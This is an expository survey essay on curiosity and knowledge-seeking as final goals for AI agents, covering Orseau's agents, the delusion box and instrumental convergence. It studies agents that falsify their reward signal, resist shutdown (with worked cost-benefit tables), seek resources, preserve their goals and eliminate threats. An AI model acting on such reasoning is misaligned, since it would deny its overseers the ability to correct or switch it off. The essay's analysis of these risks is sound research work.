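Yudkowsky generalises the point in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He observes that many people, when they first hear about the problem of making AI safe, immediately propose a simple design that they think will solve it. He recommends instead that a machine learn human values in detail. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence, edited by Schmidhuber, Looks and Kristinn Thórisson. It cites Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines but none of his work on curiosity.

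Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test simple moral principles by imagining a genie with almost unlimited power that will enforce any moral theory it is given, to the letter, throughout the universe. A genie told to maximise pleasure fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat the most pleasant experience possible. A genie told to minimise human suffering painlessly kills everyone. A genie told to satisfy people's desires may rewire them to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

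Muehlhauser and Helm do not include curiosity among the goals they test, and they mention Schmidhuber only in a footnote on self-improving machines. They concede that they cannot show that every theory fails, and they invite readers to try others. Compression progress fails the test because a powerful, literal-minded genie would build the encryption box. But in another footnote they exclude reinforcement learning agents whose only goal is to maximise reward. Such an agent might seize control of its reward signal, and it might never become superintelligent because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. Most of Schmidhuber's curious agents are of this type. A Gödel machine with compression progress as its utility function is closer to what Muehlhauser and Helm have in mind, because it reasons about its own code and hardware.

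They also cite psychological evidence that people do not know what they value. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. Before asking them to explain their choice, the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. This weakens introspective evidence for any theory of value, including Schmidhuber's recollection of grinning as his juggling improved.

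Arbital's *Complexity of value* later criticized Schmidhuber by name, citing his attempt to reduce all human value to the compression of sensory information as a cautionary lesson. The article also reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, justice, peace, and "adventure and novelty".

Arbital's general reason for expecting such reductions to fail comes from the theory of compression. Fewer than one in 10²³ strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes, a saving of 80 bits. If it takes 1,000 bytes to describe what people value, a ten-byte slogan almost certainly can't describe it. But the calculation applies to strings picked at random, and human values did not arise that way. Records of falling apples also seemed to need a long description until Newton found a short one. Arbital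 acknowledges that it has no general proof, so its case depends mostly on the failure of earlier reductions and on how little the items on Frankena's list seem to have in common.

### Replies from designers

Some people trying to build general intelligence thought the Singularity Institute was taking the wrong approach to safety. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted machines to learn what to value. In a 2001 article quoted in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, he proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

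Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a reliable way to recognize human expressions. He thought Yudkowsky was assuming a superintelligent machine that couldn't tell people from pictures of people. By 2004 Hibbard had also moved to a design in which people's agreement or disagreement corrects the machine's idea of happiness.

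Hibbard's reply works if the machine's values improve along with its knowledge. If designers fix the reward early, using a weak recogniser, a later and more intelligent machine may know that a molecular smile isn't a person and still earn reward for making one. People can correct the reward for as long as the machine accepts correction. *FAI and SSSM*, a mailing-list exchange from December 2002, raises the same issue about world models. One participant argued that a learner with a simulation model would be more robust. The other answered that such a learner can imagine new plans but still judges them by their resemblance to what earned reward before. Hibbard was defending learned values, not curiosity, since his reward depends on human happiness.

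Ben Goertzel came much closer to defending curiosity. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, but he rejected its central idea. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) argued that minds tend to organise themselves into hierarchies in which abstract concepts control concrete ones. He considered friendliness to humans a concrete value, and an unnatural one for a machine that is nothing like a human. If designers put it at the top, he expected the machine to overturn the hierarchy as it rewrote itself.

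Goertzel preferred to start with values that a program can measure mathematically, such as creating new patterns, knowing many different patterns and preserving old ones that have proved useful. His system Novamente had a "PleasureNode" that became more satisfied when the system did these things, so the system was partly rewarded for a kind of curiosity. Life and happiness were harder values to build in, because a young machine has no concept of either. Teachers would have to instil them by raising the machine's pleasure when it was around living things and happy people.

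He called compassion the key to good treatment of humans, and did not claim that a love of new patterns would make a machine kind. He warned that a machine might become superhumanly intelligent without learning to tell whether a person is happy, and might turn to mathematics or astronomical data instead. He claimed that the abstract values would last, whereas the values about life and happiness, he wrote, "do have at least a prayer of survival". If he was right, the most likely result of many rounds of self-improvement is a machine that has kept its curiosity but lost its compassion, which makes his scheme look more dangerous than he intended.

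Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, disputed the premise. He argued that goals usually cluster at a middle level of abstraction, in categories that people can still picture, such as "chair" as opposed to "furniture", and that a machine could come to think of Friendliness at that level too. He also saw no great difficulty in keeping abstract goals stable if people gave the machine feedback, even by pressing a yes or no button. Neither he nor Goertzel had a machine to test, and Goertzel, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted that same week, warned that intuitions about the stability of complex systems are very likely to be wrong, comparing them to early guesses about the weather. The warning applies equally to Goertzel's own prediction that abstract values would survive.

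The two writers disagreed mainly about how highly to rank friendliness, since *Novamente goal system*, which Goertzel drafted in March 2002, includes a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. By *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Goertzel's ideal was "Voluntary Joyous Growth", which combines open-ended growth with joy and respect for what others choose.

J. Storrs Hall was more optimistic still. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he argues that people have become better because they have become smarter, and he expects machines to surpass them in morality as well. If he is right, almost any capable learner would be safe, whatever it was rewarded for. Muehlhauser and Helm respond to one piece of his evidence, that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They say the correlation may come from human brains and societies, which have little to do with a machine's intelligence.

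### Curiosity compared with other simple goals

The argument against simple principles applies equally to any powerful machine whose only final goal is curiosity, pleasure or paperclips. Each of these goals leaves out most of Frankena's list, though curiosity overlaps with it, since the list includes knowledge and novelty but not paperclips. Yudkowsky would give curiosity little credit for this overlap, because he thinks a goal that captures most of what people value can still lead to a worthless future. Arbital illustrates this with a description of happiness that keeps 950 of its 1,000 bytes but produces none of the value.

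Curiosity is also easier to specify than happiness. Designers can measure information gain or saved bits without telling the machine what a person is, so the machine cannot confuse people with smiling faces. Arbital points out that finding the truth has a simple core, preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, which is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could discover general relativity. A machine that learned to investigate small problems would probably be able to investigate large ones too, but kindness learned in a few situations might not extend to new ones. Designers who chose curiosity would therefore be more likely to get the drive they asked for, though that drive would make no reference to people.

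The same simplicity makes curiosity more tempting as a machine's only drive. No designer would think paperclips are all that is good, but one who believed Schmidhuber's theory, in which curiosity explains science, art and humour, might see no need to add anything else. The argument against curiosity is much weaker if the designer does add something, because it is about a machine controlled by a single principle. Schmidhuber's formula allows for external reward, and Yudkowsky wanted the future to contain sympathy as well as novelty. The designer would still have to specify sympathy, which is difficult, but a machine with a fixed external goal needs that just as much.

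## Knowledge-seeking agents compared with reward-seeking and goal-seeking ones

Machines with different goals usually differ in other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of curiosity. Laurent Orseau and his colleagues avoided this problem by taking AIXI and replacing only its goal. Their agents all learn and plan in the same way, so any difference in behaviour comes from their goals.

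Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, introduced an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. He wanted an intelligence that needs no teacher. AIXI, a reward-seeking agent, needs one to define its rewards, and *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014) suggests that this makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Needing no teacher also makes a knowledge-seeker harder to control, because people who disapprove of its behavior cannot withhold a reward, as they can with a reward-seeker.

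### Ruling out possible worlds

Like AIXI, the agent treats each possible environment as a program and gives shorter programs more weight. When the agent observes something that a program did not output, it rules that program out. If ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history h, the agent's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

so it does best by ruling out as much weight as it can.

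Suppose four environments remain, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Opening a door will show whether the agent is in the first one, and pressing a switch will show whether it is in the last. If the agent opens the door, the remaining weight will be 1/2 whatever it sees. If it presses the switch, the remaining weight will be 7/8 with a probability of 7/8 and 1/8 with a probability of 1/8. That averages 0.78, so the agent opens the door.

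*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses a knowledge-seeking agent that considers only its utility a fixed number of steps ahead. Such an agent will accept a long period of learning little if it will know more at the end. It gains nothing by forgetting facts and relearning them, because only what it knows at the end counts.

A variant uses −log ρ(h), which measures surprise in bits. The door's expected value is then 1 bit and the switch's is 0.54 bits. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this variant entropy-seeking. Orseau proved that if the environment is computable and contains no randomness, the value of such agents' behavior, by their own standard, converges to the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee because it may settle for a known reward before discovering a better one. A knowledge-seeking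 agent does not face this trade-off because exploration is its only goal.

### Surprise and information

The guarantee fails in a world with real randomness. A program that includes chance gives each observation a probability, so an observation can be improbable either because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, or because it knows and still can't predict what comes next. The table compares three coins that an agent could toss once.

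| What the agent knows about the coin | Expected surprise, in bits | Part that is information | Part that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| It is either fair or two-headed, with equal chances | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| It is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal chances | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent prefers the fair coin to the doubtful one, and it would gain another bit from every further toss. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says his 2011 agent could get addicted to noise and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which one could well consider a form of self-delusion. The agent falls into this noise trap despite having unlimited computing power.

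Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the design by rewarding only the information. For a single action, the expected information gain is

G = Σ_ν w_ν Σ_e ν(e) · log₂ [ ν(e) / ξ(e) ]

Here ν is one of the possible environments, w_ν is the agent's current weight for it, and ν(e) is the probability it gives to the observation e. ξ(e) is the average of ν(e) over all environments, weighted by w_ν. If every environment gives the same probabilities, the ratio ν(e)/ξ(e) is 1 everywhere, its logarithm is 0, and the agent has no reason to act, however unpredictable the result. Storck and colleagues rewarded the same kind of quantity in 1995, but their agent only kept counts. This one considers every environment that a program with access to random numbers could simulate.

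The main theorem is that this information-seeking agent learns its true environment well enough to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but not in general what would have happened if it had acted differently. The theorem puts no limit on how long this learning takes, so it does not show how much the agent must do to the world before its predictions are good.

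The new agent also sees no value in an inescapable trap, where every observation is the same whatever the agent does. Schmidhuber's curious agents similarly gain nothing from a dark corner. Orseau thought that the new agent would not stay with one source of information for too long, and would explore elsewhere before returning to it.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked which agents would cheat if they could control what they observe. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent can send the box a program to apply to whatever arrives from the world. Until the agent does so, everything passes through unchanged. LessWrong's article *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument about AIXI, which he expected to find ways to control its own reward channel.

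Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents.

| Agent | Utility |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives at each step, from 0 to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the weight of the environments it has not ruled out |

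The reward-seeker programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, even before it is certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P and expects an average reward r without it. Trying the box is worth at least P. Ignoring the box is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), since in a world without a box the agent can never earn more than 1 per step. The agent therefore tries the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when r is 0.5. Ring and Orseau add that building the agent as a Gödel machine would not prevent this behavior.

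The goal-seeker cheats because it values reaching its goal sooner. Suppose its goal is to see full shelves in a warehouse, which takes either 11 steps of real work or one step to get a false picture from the box. If the value of success halves with each step, the real work is worth 2⁻¹¹ and the false picture is worth P × 2⁻¹, where P is the probability that the picture achieves the goal. The agent therefore prefers the picture if P exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A more patient agent would have a higher threshold, but it would still count the picture as success.

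A prediction-seeking agent makes roughly as many errors as there are bits in the description of its environment, so learning a complicated world in full takes many errors. It takes fewer to learn only that the world contains a delusion box, which lets the agent control what it observes. Once the agent believes this, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence and ignores the actual environment.

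A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because whatever sequence it programs the box to show fits every environment that contains a box, so all those environments keep their weight. To rule any of them out, the agent has to look at the world behind the box. If environments with a box had a total weight of one in a thousand, an agent that watched only its own programs could never gain more than about 10 bits of information, while the world outside might provide millions. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect but do not prove that a learning agent would behave the same way. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because many fall short of proofs.

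Orseau told MIRI that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, supports this. If the agent knows which function the box applies, it can learn no more about the world from the function's output than from its input.

Orseau suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. The four-agent comparison cannot establish that, because its goal-seeker has a goal about its observations rather than a fixed external goal. A false picture of full shelves therefore fulfils that goal as completely as full shelves would. An agent with a goal about the shelves themselves would use its world model to predict that they would be empty if it switched on the box, so it would have no reason to fake the picture.

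Bill Hibbard proposed goals of this kind in 2012. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he calls them the natural way to prevent wireheading, which means taking control of one's own reward signal. He illustrates the idea with things he cares about now, such as his health and his relations with other people. The agent must have an accurate model of its environment for this to work, but Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading, like a man who shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

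Hibbard's proposal removes much of curiosity's advantage in the comparison, but it makes the agent's utility function harder to specify. Designers would have to say which part of the agent's learned model represents the shelves, and keep that link intact as the model changes. Orseau's utility function needs no such link because it refers only to the agent's own uncertainty.

### Encrypted data as a way round the argument

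The encrypted-data device from 2009 seems to break Orseau's rule that an agent cannot surprise itself. The agent builds the device, but the keys come from electrical noise, so the agent does not know what it will see. Whether this helps the agent depends on what kind of knowledge it seeks.

An entropy-seeking agent with unlimited computing power would gain little information from the device. It can work out the key unaided, so a million encrypted zeros contain only about 128 bits of surprise. Reading a million bits directly from the electrical noise gives it a million bits of surprise, so it would leave out the cipher and observe the noise.

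An ideal information-seeker would soon lose interest in both. Once it has learned that the device draws 128 random bits and uses them to encrypt zeros, no particular key makes this description more or less likely. Every environment it still considers plausible gives the same probabilities for the next key, so the expected information gain approaches zero.

A real agent cannot work out the keys, so its designers have to decide what counts as knowledge of the environment. If the agent's hypotheses are only about how the device works, it still gains nothing from another key. If it also has a belief about the value of each hidden key, every disclosure removes 128 bits of uncertainty. This is far less than the 999,872 bits that a reward for compression progress would give for the same event, and it no longer depends on encryption, since the agent could gain as much by covering 128 tossed coins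 and then looking at them. But the supply of worthless facts is still endless, and to stop the agent from seeking them, the designers would have to separate facts worth knowing from the rest, much as Looks proposed to do with weights.

### Agents whose code can change

The agents described so far cannot be damaged. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets the same four kinds of agent rewrite their own code, in an environment that can read that code, and tests them with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can have a higher reward than it could get in any other way, provided it changes itself so that it can never again choose an action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, since the offer is by definition the best available. If it has misjudged the offer, it cannot repair the mistake.

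Like reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents, a knowledge-seeking agent could accept a genuine offer to give up its freedom to act. But the offer would have to provide more knowledge than the agent could gather in a lifetime of acting freely, and a false sensor reading would not be enough.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also write to the agent's code. Ring and Orseau added a fifth agent for comparison, whose only goal is to keep its original program. This survival agent explores as long as exploring helps it avoid danger, but it can become too cautious. Suppose the world seems to delete its code for one step whenever it chooses a certain action. After enough evidence, the agent will never try that action again, so it will not find out if the world changes.

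The reward-seeking agent turned out to behave like a survival agent, one that seeks only to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau considered a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. An intact agent can use the delusion box to give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it maximizes reward by preserving its code. It no longer has a reason to do its task, but it can still observe anyone who might interfere with it, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged.

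The goal-seeker has a harder choice, because using the box replaces its observations with false ones, which stops it from watching for threats. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal honestly or to find a safe place first and then use the box. It might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Self-deception therefore does not make a machine harmless, since anyone who tries to bring a deluded machine back to work threatens what it values.

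The prediction-seeking agent is in the same position, but for longer. Its box lets it keep predicting correctly unless the environment changes the agent's code. To protect itself, the agent would have to study the world, and it would make prediction errors while learning. Ring and Orseau think it may find the box tempting enough to remain blind to the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent also acts to survive, since it must be intact to choose informative actions. But survival alone is not enough, because an agent can keep its code forever and learn nothing. Ring and Orseau describe it as somewhat more timid than an agent that cannot die, but otherwise unchanged, and it still seeks to interact with the world outside the box. They consider it perhaps the best basis for a general intelligence among the designs they compared.

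Ring and Orseau's comparison tests reliability. An agent passes if it does what its designers wrote down, and nobody else appears in the environment. The knowledge-seeker avoids self-deception better than the other three agents, but this result is less reassuring about its effect on other people. A reward-seeker with a working delusion box needs little from the world except to be left alone, whereas the knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of its environment.

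### The agents in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested such agents in the kind of maze Aslanides had used a year earlier. The agent sensed only whether there was a wall on each side of it. It lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile looked like any other but held a dispenser that gave 100 points three times out of four. Each agent planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures per decision, and the researchers averaged its scores over 50 runs.

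In the simpler of two set-ups, the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. An information-seeker could therefore gain no more than 6.6 bits, on average, over its lifetime. After the first reward it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because whether it would dispense a reward was the only thing they still could not predict, and each attempt gave them 0.81 bits of surprise.

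In Aslanides's earlier thesis, the entropy-seekers under this model collected clearly more external reward than the agent that was trying to collect it. Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward-seeker's poor performance. The entropy-seekers did well by luck, because the maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward. A designer who judged the agents by their scores would have mistaken the entropy-seekers for the ones that best followed the designer's goal.

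In the other set-up, the agent also had to learn the layout and could expect a dispenser on any tile. All the knowledge-seekers explored more, and the information-seeker now explored the most by a wide margin. In one run it found the dispenser after 36 steps. At step 172 it was still exploring the maze, although it could have earned about 75 points a step by standing still. By step 440 it had visited more than 90 per cent of the maze and was still gaining information from old tiles, because each visit slightly improved its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward. A reward-seeking agent in the same maze effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

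The experiments confirm the theory's main predictions, but they also show that the agent's behavior depends heavily on its world model. The same agent with the same goal either finished exploring after finding one tile or was still exploring after several hundred steps, depending on what its designers had allowed it to be uncertain about. The total information an agent can gain is limited if it considers a finite number of possible worlds, but may be unlimited if that number is infinite.

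Aslanides and colleagues also found surprise awkward to plan with. Their planning method requires an upper limit on the utility an agent can receive, but −log ρ has none, because an observation can have a probability arbitrarily close to zero. They had to choose a limit without a principled basis. For information gain, the initial uncertainty provides a limit if the number of possible worlds is finite.

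### Curiosity in short bursts

A designer can combine exploration with the task by having the agent switch between the two goals. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, calculates how much information it could gain in the period ahead. If the amount exceeds a threshold, the agent seeks only information until the period ends. Otherwise it takes one step towards external reward and checks again. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties, but exploring takes up an ever smaller share of its steps. According to Leike and Hutter, the agent's expected reward, averaged over time, is guaranteed to approach the best possible, unlike AIXI's.

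This prevents interesting discoveries from competing with the task at every moment, as they can when designers simply add the two rewards. The agent still ends up as a reward-seeker, however, and exploring thoroughly makes it more likely to have found a delusion box.

### Ideal agents and real machines

None of the ideal agents can run on a computer, but some can be approximated. A problem is "limit computable" if a program can keep printing improved answers that eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. Leike and Hutter proved that a policy within any chosen distance of the best one is limit computable for both the entropy-seeker and the information-seeker, provided the agent plans for a finite time. For an exactly optimal policy, their method also needs an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. They had earlier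 found that near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable too, so by this measure seeking knowledge is no harder than seeking reward. These results don't predict how a practical robot would behave, because the program may take longer than the age of the universe to settle.

Orseau defends proofs of this kind because they give him confidence that a design "will work for more than a few days ahead". He lacks this confidence in complicated systems built from many parts. His confidence in a proven design is justified only if the proof's assumptions hold, and the convergence theorems assume that the agent gives some weight to its true environment from the start. AIXI meets this assumption by giving weight to every computable environment. A neural network covers far fewer environments and may assign certainty to something false.

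They also assume that the agent's mind is outside the world it studies. Orseau accepts this for a robot whose "skull" nothing can break, heat or drug, but he expects future machines to face a huge number of attempts to alter their code. He and Ring also studied agents whose memory the environment can rewrite, and found that such an agent would have difficulty noticing the changes. A knowledge-seeker judges its success from its record of the past, so a false record could mislead it just as a false reward misleads AIXI.

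The difference between a utility and a reward matters even more in practice. Orseau's agent compares plans by how much it would know after carrying them out, so a plan to falsify a score does badly because it would teach the agent nothing. In most of the curious agents that people have built, however, one part of the program computes the intrinsic reward and sends it as a number to another part, which learns to make the number large. If such an agent could change the number directly, it would have the same reason to do so as any reward-seeker. The delusion box result therefore applies only to curious agents that plan with the definition of knowledge itself.

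Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI from maximizing rewards to maximizing almost any utility function of its history. Orseau's entropy-seeking agents are special cases. Partly for safety, Wyeth and Hutter want a theory of agents whose final goals people can specify, because they think AIXI would arguably seek power, even to its creators' detriment, whatever rewards those creators chose. Their mathematics shows which goals make sense for an agent of this kind, but not which goals are good. Some goals have no best policy. Suppose a button works only once and gives a utility of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. They exclude such cases by requiring that events affect the utility less and less the further in the future they occur.

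Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and no method can identify them all in advance. Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how an agent should value this possibility. Many theorists interpret the missing output as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter see no strong argument for that and suggest treating it as complete ignorance of what comes next, with the agent assuming the worst. When rewards can be zero but never negative, this gives the same values as AIXI's usual formula.

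In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied agents for which death counts as a permanent reward of zero, and found that those with only negative rewards can become suicidal. The utility of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, −ρ(h), is always negative, so the agent would prefer death to any amount of knowledge if death counted as zero. Adding 1 to the utility doesn't change the agent's choices between futures in which it survives, but it makes death the worst outcome.

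## Whether a drive to learn leads to seeking power and taking risks

A machine with a harmless goal may still have reasons to do harm. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended a similar idea, called instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these help with so many final goals. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel driven to, and a machine would seek power for a similarly practical reason.

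Bostrom's closest example to curiosity is a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of π. He argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. Whether this applies to an agent that wants to learn depends largely on how much it could ever gain.

### Survival

When someone switches an agent off, it loses whatever it could still have gained. Suppose four robots will each last 1,000 days. The 100-clip robot has to make 100 paperclips, at 10 a day. The clip maximiser works at the same speed, but its goal is to make as many clips as possible. The finite learner studies a subject containing 1,000 bits of information, and each day it learns a tenth of what it doesn't yet know. The endless learner gains 10 bits a day and never runs out of new material.

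| Robot | Left to gain after 5 days | After 20 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-clip robot | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clip maximiser | 9,950 | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Finite learner | 590 | 122 | 0.03 |
| Endless learner | 9,950 | 9,800 | 9,000 |

The 100-clip robot keeps a remainder of 0.1 because it allows for a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has miscounted. The endless learner has as much reason to survive as the clip maximiser. The finite learner ends up like the 100-clip robot, but takes longer.

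Whether a learner can run out of reward depends on which reward its designers choose. Compression progress has no limit, because the encryption box can supply new bits forever, but information gain can be limited. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain, even if it considers infinitely many possible worlds.

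Neither Schmidhuber's curious agent nor Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent needs a separate goal of survival. Schmidhuber's formula already takes the agent's lifespan into account, and Ring and Orseau expected their agent to protect itself. Curious programs trained on video games have also learned to avoid dying.

According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text from Omohundro's website, a system can protect its goals by making copies of itself and spreading them out. For a paperclip maximiser, a reliable copy is nearly as good as the original, because it doesn't matter which machine makes the clips. Schmidhuber's reward, however, counts only bits saved on the agent's own history, so a copy's discoveries add nothing to the original's reward unless the copy sends them back. The learner therefore has a stronger reason than the maximiser to keep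 one particular machine, or at least one particular record, in existence.

### Resources

An agent rewarded for compressing its data can't save more bits than its sensors deliver, so doubling the sensor data doubles its maximum reward. Storage is the resource it needs least. At 100,000 bits per second, the rate Schmidhuber suggested for a human life, a year of raw data fills about 400 gigabytes. Computation and energy matter more because the agent has to find regularities in the data as well as record it.

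The 100-clip robot needs some wire and a little electricity, but Bostrom warns that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips can lead to unlimited demands if the agent faces no penalty for effort. Having made the clips, it could check them, then check its checks, using ever more resources. If the agent starts with a one-in-a-thousand doubt that it succeeded, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first check is worth 0.0009 of the goal, the second 0.00009, and so on. Subtracting 0.0001 for each check would stop the agent after one. The same penalty would stop a learner with a finite goal from pursuing the last fraction of a bit, but it would hardly slow a learner with an endless goal.

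The unbounded learner and the paperclip maximiser have similar reasons to expand. Bostrom notes that a machine able to build self-reproducing space probes could collect the resources of a large part of the universe with one successful launch. The paperclip maximiser would send the probe for material, while the learner would send it for both material and new observations.

A clip maximiser and a curious machine differ most in how they value intelligence and knowledge. A clip maximiser has no use for a fact that never affects its decisions, just as the medical machine orders a blood test only if the result might change the treatment. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A clip maximiser with a settled method might likewise shed abilities it no longer needs. A curious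 machine has a use for any ability that would help it learn something, even if what it learns has no practical use.

### Keeping the goal and staying switched on

An agent will usually achieve more of its current goal if it keeps that goal. If engineers turned a learner into a clip-maker, it would learn only what clip-making required, so the learner has a reason to prevent the change. The clip maximiser has an equally strong reason to avoid becoming a learner, while the 100-clip robot has little reason to resist a change once it has made its clips. A learner's goal may also be easier to preserve, because a reward for information gain, unlike a goal about clips, does not have to be redefined when the agent's world model changes.

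Bostrom lists exceptions, including that an agent may change its goals so that others will trust it, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal. Self-Aware Systems discusses hypothetical criminal machines that accept law-abiding goals to avoid being locked up. A learner might accept a permanent rule against experimenting on people in return for access to a laboratory, if it expected to learn more that way.

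An agent has reason to resist shutdown both to survive and to keep its goal. Suppose each of the four robots loses 10 units by resisting and succeeds half the time. On day 20, the 100-clip robot would lose 10 units to gain 0.05, so it lets its owners switch it off. The finite learner would gain 61 and resists, though by day 100 it no longer would. The clip maximiser and the endless learner would each gain 4,900. On day 5, with half the clips unmade, even the 100-clip robot would gain 25 by resisting, so a bounded goal does little to prevent resistance until the agent has nearly achieved it.

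### Empowerment

In this argument, power is only a means to learning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that reducing uncertainty leads an agent to seek control directly, even when doing so brings no immediate gain in reward.

Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future. If z is a sequence of actions and s the state that follows, then

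empowerment = max E[ log p(z | s) / p(z) ]

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing z. The ratio is large when an observer could work out from the result what the agent did. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions can reach nine different squares in two moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. In a corridor where it can only go left or right, it can reach three squares, which gives 1.6 bits. In a locked cell where nothing it does makes a difference, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero in front of a roulette wheel that the agent can't influence, however unpredictable the wheel is.

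The derivation starts from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the distance, measured as relative entropy, between the agent's current mixture of policies and the optimal policy.

1. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so they replace p(z | s) with an approximation q(z | s). The result, variational empowerment, equals the true information minus the gap between p and q.
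2. They identify p(z | s) with the optimal policy and q(z | s) with the agent's current mixture, so that the gap becomes the distance in the penalty.
3. As Self-AIXI learns, this distance shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises.
4. They conclude that an ideal agent, in becoming optimal, also maximises empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the algebra. Closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment accurate but doesn't increase empowerment itself. A prisoner in the locked cell can learn the best policy available there, close the gap completely and still have no power. The agent would have a reason to leave the cell if its objective rewarded the true information term, but Self-AIXI's objective contains only the penalty. The second step is also doubtful, because the chance that certain actions led to a result generally differs from the chance that an optimal agent would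 choose them.

Hayashi and Takahashi list three idealised assumptions: the agent gives some weight to its true environment, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment. They report no experiments. The argument also depends on curiosity and empowerment going together, which they don't always do. An astronomer can learn a great deal about stars without being able to move one, and the operator of a familiar control room has plenty of power but nothing to learn.

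AIXI's planning has also been connected with active inference, a theory associated with Karl Friston. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that an agent of this kind values what it learns as well as what happens in the world, and that it can reduce a mismatch between its beliefs and the world by changing either one. For example, someone who expects a quiet evening can revise that expectation or lock the door to keep visitors out. An agent that minimises uncertainty might therefore make its surroundings simpler.

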